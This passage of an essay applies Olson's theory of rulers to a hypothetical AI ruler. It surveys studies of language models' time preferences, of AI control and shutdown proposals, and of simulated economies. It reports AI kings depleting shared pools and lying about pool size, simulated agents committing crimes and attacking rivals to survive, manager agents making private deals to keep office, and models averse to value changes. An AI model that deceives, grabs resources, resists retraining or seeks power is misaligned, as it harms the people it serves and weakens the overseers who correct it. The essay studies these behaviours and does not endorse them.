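| 0 | 8% | 57.5 | seizes it |
| 2% | 3% | 97 | seizes it |
| 1% | 1% | 247.5 | leaves the mill |

In the fourth row, neither the discounting nor the risk would be enough on its own. The ruler would value the tax at 250 with only the discounting and at about 162 with only the risk.

In the test, the ruler is assumed to get 100 by selling the mill or breaking it up. If it could instead run the mill as well as the owner does, it would collect 10 a year rather than 5, and a ruler with a 2 per cent discount rate would value that at 500. Patience would then make seizure more attractive. The owner would be safe only if the ruler ran mills so badly that they yielded less than the tax, or if seizing one mill stopped people from building others. Human rulers have often run seized businesses badly, but an AI ruler might run them well. Its restraint would then depend mostly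 on whether it wanted people to keep building.

### Whether backups make a ruler patient

Thompson infers that a system with backups would be patient because most of its existence is ahead of it. But an agent's lifespan doesn't determine how much it cares about the future. Olson notes that citizens of secure democracies set up trusts for their great-grandchildren and foundations that they expect to last indefinitely, so people can care about things that will happen long after they die. An agent could also exist for a million years and care only about the next ten minutes.

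In reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding them, developers choose how far into the future rewards count. *MONA* (2025) explains that an agent ordinarily learns to maximize the sum of its current and future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. The paper proposes a short-sighted form of training that counts only the reward for the next action. Developers could back up both kinds of agent just as easily. Neither the training setting nor the existence of backups determines what the finished system will want.

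Thompson's paperclip maker is patient because of its goal. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, with no deadline, one made a thousand years from now counts as much as one made today. If it wanted as many as possible by the end of the decade, it would have no reason to spare any mill in the last few years before that deadline, however many backups it had.

A better argument for expecting patience is that competition for power might select for it. In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that if people differ in patience, the most patient will eventually own all the capital, because they go on saving after the others have stopped. Patient AI systems might come to rule in the same way, but the process takes a long time and requires secure property. If the first system to seize the chip factories wins, competition may favour haste instead.

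### What tests of today's models have found

Several groups have tried to measure time preference in language models. In *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests, researchers asked 16 models to choose, on a user's behalf, between 100 dollars now and a larger sum in a month, six months, a year or five years. They asked each model every question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and calculated the yearly interest rate that best fitted its choices.

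The discount rates ranged from 3.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5's was 4.9 per cent, Claude 4.5 Opus's 5.3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 11.3. Eleven of the 16 models had rates above 5 per cent, and a ruler with any of those rates would seize the mill. Anyone with the files could store and copy all 16 models indefinitely, so lifespan cannot explain why one discounts the future three times as steeply as another.

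The models were choosing for somebody else, though, and their rates look like ordinary returns on savings and investments, so they may have been giving financial advice. When the researchers told 15 of them which interest rate the user wanted, each model followed it at least 94 per cent of the time. These choices may not show what a model would do with its own money.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, measured what models prefer by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes. One set of choices was between $1,000 now and a multiple of that sum one to sixty months later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a *hyperbolic* curve. Under ordinary discounting, value falls by the same percentage every year. Under hyperbolic discounting, the percentage is high at first and then shrinks, as it tends to in people. The hyperbolic curve fitted better in larger models, although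 the main analysis left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

Hyperbolic discounting would make a ruler's promises less reliable. Suppose a forest will be worth 100 if cut in ten years and 130 if cut in eleven, and the ruler divides the value of anything t years away by 1 + t/2. Today, the ruler values cutting in the tenth year at 16.7 and in the eleventh at 20, so it promises to wait. When the tenth year comes, cutting at once is worth 100 and waiting only 86.7, so it cuts the trees and breaks a promise it made sincerely.

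Other studies cast doubt on whether models have stable time preferences. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, and found that most of them, including several reasoning models, chose in ways that did not fit standard discounting. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire and found that their discount rates were three to eight times lower than those of human controls. If the questionnaire's daily rates hold for half a year, 100 dollars due then would be worth about 30 dollars now to the people and between 56 and 77 to the models. It would be worth about 97 to a typical model in *EconEvals*, so the models that took the questionnaire were more patient than people but less patient than those in *EconEvals*.

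Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked 30 models to choose between 20,000 dollars in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, in a scenario where the money was needed within one to five years. Only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B chose the larger one about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option was listed first. Only the leading commercial models got at least 95 per cent right, and the smaller Claude models among them seemed to use a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

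In the experiment that bears most directly on Thompson's inference, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a direction in Qwen3-4B's internal activity associated with long-term choices and strengthened it while the model was running. At the best setting, this raised the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4-fold, and pushing the other way made the model more short-term. The researchers call this suggestive evidence, and stronger pushes spoiled the model's writing. Still, they changed how patient the model seemed without changing how long it could exist.

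Prompts can also make models more patient. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later rewards when a prompt encouraged them to think about the future. The models that reasoned properly about time also favoured the future when deciding as AI systems. This is the closest these studies come to supporting Thompson. But it describes how models answer questions about themselves, and a ruler's patience would matter most when waiting meant a real loss.

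### Before the ruler is secure

Even a patient AI system might have enemies for some years after taking power. Suppose it discounts the future by 2 per cent a year and has a 20 per cent chance of losing power in each of its first five years, after which nobody can remove it. When it takes power, it values the tax on the mill at about 87, so it seizes the mill. If the danger lasted only four years, the tax would be worth about 106 and it would leave the mill alone. Once secure, it would value the same tax at 250, so people could lose their property to a ruler that would have respected it a few years later.

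How insecurity affects a ruler's treatment of its subjects depends as much on who could remove the ruler as on how likely they are to succeed. Insecurity might make an AI ruler kinder, as the threat of revolt may have done in Oman, if ordinary people could still switch it off or refuse to work. If the threat came from an army or another AI system, the ruler would have reason to take from ordinary people to pay for its defence.

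An AI ruler could also lose power while still running. If its developers regained control and retrained it for another purpose, the effect on its present goals would be much like that of a coup. In *Utility Engineering*, larger models were more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues point out that this does not mean today's models actively resist such changes. If later systems kept this aversion, they would count retraining as a risk to their tenure. Backups would not reduce that risk, because somebody else would control the copies.

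### Heirs and upgrades

Olson thought that a king who cared about his dynasty would look further ahead than one who cared only about his own reign. He also noticed that an independent body with the power to choose the next king could also remove the present one, so an absolute ruler cannot allow such a body. Subjects therefore cannot be sure what will happen when he dies. Olson thought this uncertainty helped to explain why so many countries passed the crown from father to son, although a king's son is hardly ever the most able person for the job.

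An AI ruler could avoid some of this. It could build and test its successor in advance, then hand over power when the successor was ready. If both wanted paperclips, the ruler would lose nothing by stepping aside, which would make the new system a better heir than a prince. But a ruler that valued only its own rewards might care no more about a new version than about a stranger.

A ruler might also value its successors' taxes, but less than its own. Suppose a ruler with a 2 per cent discount rate replaces itself with a new version every ten years. If it values the taxes each version collects at 80 per cent of the previous version's, the tax on the mill is worth about 131 to it, so it leaves the mill alone. If it values them at 50 per cent, the tax is worth about 76, and it seizes the mill. It spares the mill only if that share is at least about two thirds.

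An AI ruler might not be sure that an upgraded successor would share its goals, since its own makers would have failed to pass on theirs if it had seized power against their wishes. If in doubt, it could put off the upgrade and remain less capable than it might be, or take what it wanted before handing over power.

*Utility Engineering* reports what it calls preliminary evidence about whether models value their successors. It scored outcomes by how much they would help other AI systems spread and how similar those systems were to the model. The models' preferences matched these scores moderately well, with some models above 50 per cent. Choosing between written descriptions of copies is very different from giving up income so that a copy can have it later.

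### The dispute over short-sighted AI

If patience makes a ruler gentler, people might want AI systems to be patient, but several AI safety researchers have argued for the opposite. Thompson names Joseph Carlsmith and Elliott Thornley among those who suggest that systems with short-term interests are less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. He warns that making AI short-sighted could backfire, because a powerful system that cared little about the future would take resources in especially harmful ways.

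The other side's reasoning begins with a simple model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, described in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). An agent can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right, or shut down for ever. Each room leaves it several things to do and shutdown leaves it only one, so for most of the rewards it might have, something in one of the rooms will be better than being shut down. Extremely patient agents, which care about their average reward over the very long run, therefore tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents, those with a discount factor near 1, tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

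*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* adds that avoiding shutdown leads to catastrophe only if the agent thinks it must disempower humanity to stay running. Getting from the rooms to a world ruler therefore takes several more steps. But the general point about patience is sound, because a system that cares only about today has little reason to begin a plan that would bring it power in three years.

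*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that Thornley's proposal aims for agents that prefer one possible history to another only if both last the same length of time. This is different from simple short-sightedness. Such an agent may strongly prefer a ten-year history with 50 coins to a ten-year history with 20, but it has no preference between either of them and a history that ends after one year. It therefore has no reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

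Cullen and colleagues have trained agents in this way on small grids, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. The reward encourages an agent to be equally likely to run for each possible length of time, and to collect as many coins as it can in whatever time it gets. These agents can still plan ahead. A ruler of this kind that knew it would rule for thirty years would leave the mill alone, because thirty years of tax brings in 150. If it knew it would rule for ten, it would seize the mill. The proposal limits how much an agent wants to last, and Thompson's warning about systems that ignore the future mostly doesn't apply to it.

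*MONA* is closer to what Thompson has in mind, since it trains systems to consider only the reward for their next action. This is meant to stop them from learning long sequences of steps that earn reward in ways nobody intended. But people choose that reward by judging whether the action will have good results later, so the foresight comes from them. Such a system would have trouble seizing power by a plan with many steps, because each step would have to look good to the person judging it. If it somehow came to rule with nobody left to judge it, it would be much like Thompson's impatient monopolist.

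The researchers whom Thompson answers want to make it less likely that an AI system will ever rule, while he asks how it would behave if it did. Thompson does not weigh the chance of a takeover against its consequences, but an example with invented figures shows how they could be compared. If a patient system had a 10 per cent chance of taking power and would then leave people 40 per cent of what they would otherwise have had, their expected loss would be 6 per cent. A short-sighted system that would leave them nothing would be safer to build if its chance of taking power were below 6 per cent. If the patient system would use people's land for its machines, people would do no better under it than under the short-sighted one, and short-sighted training would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a takeover at all.

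Thompson's warning is strongest for systems that are only moderately short-sighted. A system that discounted the future by 10 per cent a year would be patient enough to carry out a three-year plan for taking power, but once in power it would value the tax on the mill at 50 and seize the mill. Training that made systems only somewhat less patient could therefore produce the rulers he fears.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

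Even a patient and secure ruler may fail to persuade people to invest, because they cannot see how patient it is. Olson pointed out that no court can make an autocrat keep his promises, and he knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had respected their subjects' property and contracts throughout.

The theory of repeated dealings offers a partial substitute for courts. People may trust a ruler if breaking its word would cost it more in later years than it would gain now. In the earlier example of a ruler that capped its share at 45 per cent, people's trust raised output from 80 to 100 and the ruler's yearly take from 40 to 45. Suppose it breaks the promise once the harvest is in and takes 90. It gains an extra 45 that year, but people go back to producing 80, so it loses 5 in every later year. With a discount factor of δ, it keeps its word if

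5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 45, which gives δ ≥ 0.9

A secure ruler with a discount factor of 0.95 keeps the promise, because the taxes it would lose by breaking it are worth 95 to it. If the same ruler has an 8 per cent chance of losing power each year, its effective discount factor falls to about 0.87 and those taxes are worth about 35, so it breaks the promise.

This works only if people already believe the promise. If they expect the ruler to break it, they produce 80 whatever it says, so the ruler loses nothing by breaking it. A new ruler has no record of keeping its word and would have to earn trust gradually, for instance by leaving small holdings alone until people were willing to risk larger ones. An AI system might have a good record from years of serving people, but if it had taken power by deceiving them, that record would count against it.

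The threat that supports the promise is also weaker against a permanent ruler than it was against kings. A banker cheated by a king could lend to somebody else, but subjects with nowhere to go can only produce less, which makes them poorer too. The threat also loses its force if the ruler expects to stop needing their work. Even if the ruler is perfectly secure, an 8 per cent yearly chance that machines will make that work worthless affects the promise just as an 8 per cent chance of losing power does. If everybody knew the year in which this would happen, the promise might fail much sooner. The ruler would have nothing to lose by breaking it in the final year, so people would produce less that year whatever the ruler did. The ruler would then have nothing to lose by breaking the promise the year before, and so on back to the present.

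England after 1688 is the best-known historical case of a ruler becoming more credible. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that the Stuart kings had trouble borrowing because nobody could hold them to their word. They had forced people to lend to them and dismissed judges who ruled against them, and in 1672 Charles II stopped paying many of his creditors. After the revolution, the Crown could raise taxes only with Parliament's consent, Parliament could see how the money was spent, and judges became harder to remove. The Crown could no longer easily cheat its lenders, so it could borrow far more. Government debt grew from about 1 million pounds in 1688 to nearly 17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on long-term loans fell from about 14 per cent in the early 1690s to about 3 per cent by the 1730s.

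Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Interest rates took decades to fall, and wars pushed them up in the meantime. The economic historian Gregory Clark found no change in the returns on private land around 1688, though a change would be expected if property had suddenly become safer. But the main point applies here even if rates fell slowly. The new arrangements restrained the Crown because Parliament was strong enough to remove a king and had just done so. An AI ruler could set up a parliament and courts, but if it could overrule them, they would bind it no more than a promise would.

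### A ruler whose code people could read

Unlike a king, a digital ruler could try letting people read its mind. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs that can read one another's code can cooperate in a single encounter, even where each would gain by cheating. Each program cooperates only if the other's code is the same as its own. This requires no court or history of good behaviour, because each program's code reveals what it will do.

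An AI ruler might publish its code in the hope that people would trust it for the same reason. They would first have to know that the published code was the code it was running. Some chips can produce a signed record of the program they are running, but people would have to trust whoever made the chips, and a ruler of the whole world would control the factories. They would also have to know that the ruler had no other systems that were not bound by that code.

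Then they would have to understand what they were reading. A modern AI system consists mostly of billions of numbers, and Thompson himself notes that designers cannot yet reliably tell when and why even simple systems will pursue particular subgoals. In their study of Qwen3-4B, Rios-Sialer and colleagues could read the model's short-term or long-term choice from its internal activity at one layer with 99 per cent accuracy, but changing its behaviour worked best several layers earlier, so the place where a preference is easiest to see may not be the place that controls it. The researchers suggest watching a system's internal activity for signs that its attitude to time is drifting, and stepping in if it does. That could help developers who are still in charge, but subjects who noticed the drift in their ruler could only produce less or hide what they had.

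Even code that everyone understood would bind a ruler only while the ruler could not change it. A ruler might give up its ability to change the code, for example by giving a second system the keys and the power to punish it. But if the second system were strong enough to punish the ruler, the ruler would no longer rule alone, and people would have to ask who restrained the second system. If the second system were too weak, the ruler could take back the keys. The aversion to value changes that Mazeika and colleagues found would help a little, since a ruler that wanted to keep its goals would be easier to predict, but this would not comfort people if the goals were bad.

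People could have more confidence in several AI systems that shared power than in one that ruled alone. In Olson's account of 1689, no group in England was strong enough to defeat the rest, and their followers were too intermingled for each leader to set up a small autocracy. The groups agreed to a parliament that included them all, with independent judges as insurance against one another. AI systems in a similar stalemate might make a similar agreement, and could check one another's code far better than people could. But the agreement of 1689 protected those who had the power to upset it. Olson thought that other groups later won the vote because those who already had it gained from dealing with them and would have been harmed by suppressing them. To be included in an agreement among AI systems, people would likewise need to be useful to those systems and able to make suppression harmful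 to them.

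## How AI systems behave when they tax, govern or manage shared resources

No AI system rules anyone permanently, but researchers have studied how AI systems behave when put in charge of small economies, most of them simulated.

In the AI Economist (2020), Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce trained simulated workers to gather materials, build houses and trade, while another program learned to tax them. Unlike a bandit, that program was rewarded for both higher output and more equal incomes. On a measure combining the two, its taxes did 16 per cent better than a schedule based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The workers also learned, and some cut their taxes by shifting income from one tax period to another.

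In 2022, Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind trained an AI system to find a rule for dividing a shared fund that real people would vote for. Four players with unequal amounts of money decided how much to pay into the fund, which then grew and was divided among them. The AI's rule rewarded people for the share of their own money they had put in, and gave almost nothing to anyone who had put in less than about half. Most players preferred it to an equal split and to a rule that paid people in proportion to their contributions.

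Researchers have since used language models as the planner. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, both set taxes and played 100 workers, whose skills matched the spread of American incomes and who chose how many hours to work. The planner aimed to maximise the workers' welfare, with more weight on the poor, and all the revenue went back to them in equal shares. Its taxes raised welfare by 93 per cent compared with American federal rates, and small changes by the researchers increased the gain to 114 per cent. Part of the gain may come from the definition of welfare, under which a worker who disliked its tax rates lost about half its welfare. A schedule that satisfied everyone could therefore nearly double the total without making anyone richer.

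The planner also had to wait to learn the effect of new tax rates, because workers took about 120 steps to adjust their hours. It reached 62 per cent of the best possible welfare when it could change the rates every 8 steps, and 90 per cent when it could change them every 128. A ruler looking for the revenue-maximizing rate would face the same problem, since a tax rise seems to have no downside until people start working less.

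*TaxAgent* (2025) judged a language-model planner by equality multiplied by productivity over 120 simulated months, and found that it made incomes more equal without much loss of output. None of these planners kept anything for itself, and all of the welfare weight was on their subjects. They show that AI systems can learn how people respond to taxes, which a selfish ruler would also need to do, but they cannot show whether a ruler that kept the money would limit what it took.

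Karten and colleagues tested something closer to self-interested rule when they let workers elect a planner from among themselves every tax year. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other. Each had a welfare score of about 8,000, and the third worker's score was about a quarter lower. The pair left the third worker fairly well off, as McGuire and Olson's model of a ruling majority would predict. But this was one tiny society. In a society of 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with the changes.

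### Kings and shared pools

A separate line of experiments began with GovSim (2024), which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built to see whether language models could share a resource without destroying it. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave doubles each month, up to that limit, and the fishery collapses if less than 5 tons remain. They can therefore catch 50 tons in total every month, but each would gain by catching more. As Borah notes in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models kept the fishery from collapsing, mostly because the others did not think through the long-term effects of their catches. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) confirmed the results and found that a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, did about as well as GPT-4-turbo, one of the models that had succeeded.

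Borah added a ruler. Four copies of one model, playing three peasants and a king, share a pool of $120. In each round, the peasants may each take up to $30 without seeing one another's choices. The king then sees what they took and may take any amount of the rest. If at least $12 is left, it doubles, up to $120. Otherwise the pool is gone for good. An agent scores a third of a point for every dollar it takes, and all four agents score a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool. The game lasts at most 12 rounds, and the agents know how many remain.

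Under the game's scoring, a king has good reason to hold back. Suppose the peasants take $12 each, as GPT-4o's peasants did, so that $84 remains. A king that takes all of it scores 28 and ends the game. A king that takes $24 scores 23 and leaves $60, which doubles back to $120. If it does this for eleven rounds and takes everything in the twelfth, it scores 281 in total. If the game had no last round, restraint would be the better choice under Thompson's condition at any discount factor above about 0.18, so even a very impatient king should hold back.

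Most of them did not. The table gives the average number of rounds the pool lasted over five runs with each model, first when all four agents had equal power, then under a "boss" that moved last but could take at most $30, and finally under a king.

| Model | Equals | Boss, limited to $30 | King, no limit | King's average share of what the peasants left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 30% |
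| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 40% |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 96% |

Borah tested five other models, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash did as well as GPT-4o under a king. Its king took 15 per cent of what the peasants left, and the pool survived every run.

The models that ruined their pools as kings could usually tell which strategy paid more. Borah asked the six models in the table whether taking everything at once or a sustainable amount would pay more over several rounds, and they answered between 92 and 96 per cent of the questions correctly. Yet a GPT-4o-mini king that found $78 left took $72 of it, explaining that this would maximize its payoff. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved the same way when Borah called the players Agent A and Agent D, so the word "king" was not the cause.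 Thompson's argument assumes that an AI system economizes, but these kings wasted nearly everything they could have had. A more capable ruler would probably make fewer such mistakes, so these results are better evidence about the models Borah tested than about a superintelligence.

GPT-5's pool collapsed for a different reason. The king and the peasants both took more than it could sustain, though the king took only about a third of what was left in the first round. Many peasants reasoned that holding back was pointless when the king could take whatever they left. They had nothing to invest in, but they distrusted their ruler much as Olson expected an autocrat's subjects to. Under a boss, GPT-5's workers took only about $9 each, and the pool lasted all 12 rounds in every run, although the boss took about $30 every time.

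In another version, only the king could see the size of the pool, and it announced a figure before the peasants chose. Across the six models, kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated the pool so that the peasants would leave more. The pool did not collapse significantly sooner than it did under an honest king, but the lying made the agents' scores less equal.

### What kings do when the end is near

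GPT-4o's kings are the clearest sign that an AI ruler's restraint can depend on its future. In the eleventh round they took about $15, reasoning that a full pool would be worth more later. In the twelfth and last round they took about $75, reasoning that sustainability no longer mattered. Borah found that both kings and peasants gave this reason in every GPT-4o run that reached the last round. Olson expected a ruler to behave this way when his tenure was about to end.

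Borah also compares the kings with people. In the experiment on which the game is based, Cox, Ostrom and Walker had 19 groups of four play a single round, and the human kings took $18.16 on average. That was only about a quarter of what was there, judging by the peasants' average takings, even though the kings had no later rounds to protect and would have earned the most by taking everything. GPT-4o's kings took a similar amount, $17.40, in their first round, when they had eleven rounds to come, but about four times as much when they had none. Something other than a lasting stake must have restrained the people, and GPT-4o seems to have had less of it.

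Borah's kings reigned for at most 12 rounds, so the study does not show how they would behave if their reigns were longer or had no fixed end. Researchers have varied how much the future matters in games between equals. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) used discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99 in a game where agents choose whether to give something up for one another, and most models gave more when the future counted for more. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) used a repeated two-player game that could end after any round. When the chance of ending was 75 per cent, Gemini quickly turned to cheating, while OpenAI's model kept cooperating and did very badly.

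*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gives reason to doubt that such changes come from strategic reasoning. One model with 32 billion parameters contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens to a common fund when the game had no fixed end, while smaller models did not distinguish between fixed and open-ended games. None of the models reasoned backward from a known last round. The larger model seems to have associated open-ended games with cooperation without working out why cooperation would benefit it. A ruler like that might be gentle because its instructions mentioned a long reign, and stop being gentle if someone described the same reign differently.

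### Subjects who produce something

Borah's peasants are a poor substitute for Olson's because the pool regrows by itself and they only use it up. A king with no peasants could take $60 in every round and score 35 instead of 23. The king's restraint protects the pool, and the peasants benefit only because they share it.

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, give the agent in charge a stake in what the others do. In every round, five agents receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60 per cent and the agents share it equally, so each gets back only 0.32 of every token it puts in. One agent is the manager. It sees what everyone contributed and can spend tokens on rewards or punishments, and each token spent on punishment takes three from the agent punished.

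A worker who keeps all 20 tokens gains 13.6, and the manager can wipe out that gain by spending 5 tokens. If the threat makes the worker contribute everything, the manager gets 6.4 more in every later round. This gives the manager a small encompassing interest, a reason to enforce the rules even if it cares only about its own tokens.

When the models had no manager and could not talk to one another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed something in every round, Grok 3 in 16 per cent of rounds and Qwen Plus in none. With a manager, Grok contributed in every round and Qwen in 56 to 76 per cent, though Qwen still broke promises. Seyedin and colleagues credit the manager with the increase. But the groups with managers could also talk. In a separate experiment without managers, talk alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5 to 95 per cent and Qwen's to 62 per cent, so the manager may have added little.

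The managers could punish workers but could not take their tokens, so the experiment does not show how much they would have taken. Agents voted for a manager every five rounds. When the job came with a salary of 5 tokens a round, every model except GPT-4o offered private deals to win or keep it. Single-model groups never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in only 8.3 per cent of theirs. Seyedin and colleagues did not examine whether managers treated workers better the longer they stayed.

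In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five AI agents share a fishery without a manager. They write their own laws as short computer programs, which can fine members, move fish between them or expel somebody. These laws raised survival by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the gain disappeared when the lake could not feed all five. The agents often proposed laws that would have saved the group by expelling members, but almost always voted them down. Instructions could make the agents more or less willing to sacrifice others or themselves.

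These agents were deciding whether to expel people who were no use to the group. Their reluctance is mildly reassuring, because a ruler's subjects would be in the same position once machines outproduce them. But each agent had a vote and might have been expelled itself, while a ruler deciding whether to clear its subjects off their land would face neither restraint.

### Towns, a shop and a minister

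Emergence AI, a company in New York, built five simulated towns with 10 AI agents each and let them run for up to 15 days. Donmez (2026) reports in *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI* that all the agents survived in the town run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recorded no crimes. Gemini 3 Flash's agents committed 683 crimes. Grok 4.1 Fast's agents committed 183 in about four days, by which time all of them were dead. GPT-5-mini's agents committed two crimes but didn't do what they needed to survive, and died out within a week.

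The fifth town mixed the models, and there the Claude agents also took up theft and coercion. These are the company's own findings, and it ran only one town for each model, so another run might have ended differently. But if a model's conduct depends so much on its neighbours, people could not infer from its good behaviour when it rules alone how it would treat them while competing with other systems.

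In 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real business, a small shop in its office, for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold some goods for less than it had paid and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. The model undercharged its customers, probably because Anthropic had trained it to be helpful to the people who wrote to it.

The best-known AI system with a government title is Albania's Diella, an AI-generated character that Prime Minister Edi Rama presented in September 2025 as minister for public procurement. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and his government gave no details of human oversight. But MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that procurement will not be left to Diella alone. In an undated notice from Albania's Media and Information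 Agency, the economy minister still describes using AI in procurement as a goal for the following autumn. Diella therefore probably has much less power than its title suggests.

### How models weigh people against themselves

Besides testing time preferences, *Utility Engineering* tried to measure how much today's models care about people. It asked models to choose between different numbers of lives and different people's wellbeing, and calculated exchange rates from their answers. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of an average middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. It also valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States.

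A ruler with such values would treat people differently depending on where they lived, and some countries would be in the position of McGuire's colony. The method also assumes that value rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. Taken literally, this means losing nine tenths of eight billion people would be no worse than losing nine people out of ten, so a ruler with these values might be content to keep a small remnant alive. But these values come from answers to questions about imaginary outcomes, where the model gives up nothing whichever option it picks.

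*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) gave models something to lose in a simulation where two agents were running out of energy. Each could share its energy or attack the other to take more. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the instructions described the situation as a game. Claude models tended to share, and GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini never attacked. The published averages fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one. The victims were other AI agents, and a model might treat people better. The effect of the word "game" is a bigger problem, because it suggests that a model's behaviour in an obvious simulation may be a poor guide to what it would do if it believed the stakes were real.

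### The missing test

None of these experiments tests Olson's mechanism directly, and no published study that does has turned up. His argument depends on subjects who produce less when the ruler takes more, and on a ruler that keeps what it takes. Borah's kings kept what they took, but their peasants produced nothing. In *LLM Economist*, workers adjusted their hours when taxes changed, but the planner kept none of the tax revenue.

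Researchers could combine the two without much difficulty. They could tell the planner in *LLM Economist* to collect as much as it can for itself, announce reigns of different lengths, and let workers build up property that the planner could seize. If Olson is right, a planner with a long reign should tax at close to the revenue-maximizing rate and leave the property alone, while one with a short reign should seize it. In some runs, the researchers could also offer the planner machines that would bring in more than the workers' taxes, to see whether it kept the workers once it no longer needed them.

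Such a test would still depend on what its designers asked for. *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), which takes its title from Hobbes, lets agents rob one another in a world without government, and some end up ruling others. But the designers told the agents that any agent that gives in to a robber becomes its subordinate and may never act against it. They also explained when giving in is the better choice. So the designers had already decided how one agent could come to rule another.

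It would also be hard to make a model depend on its subjects. Feng Yu-hsiang had to feed an army from what his peasants grew. When a model playing a king ruins its simulated peasants, its score falls, but the company that runs the model keeps paying for its electricity and computers.
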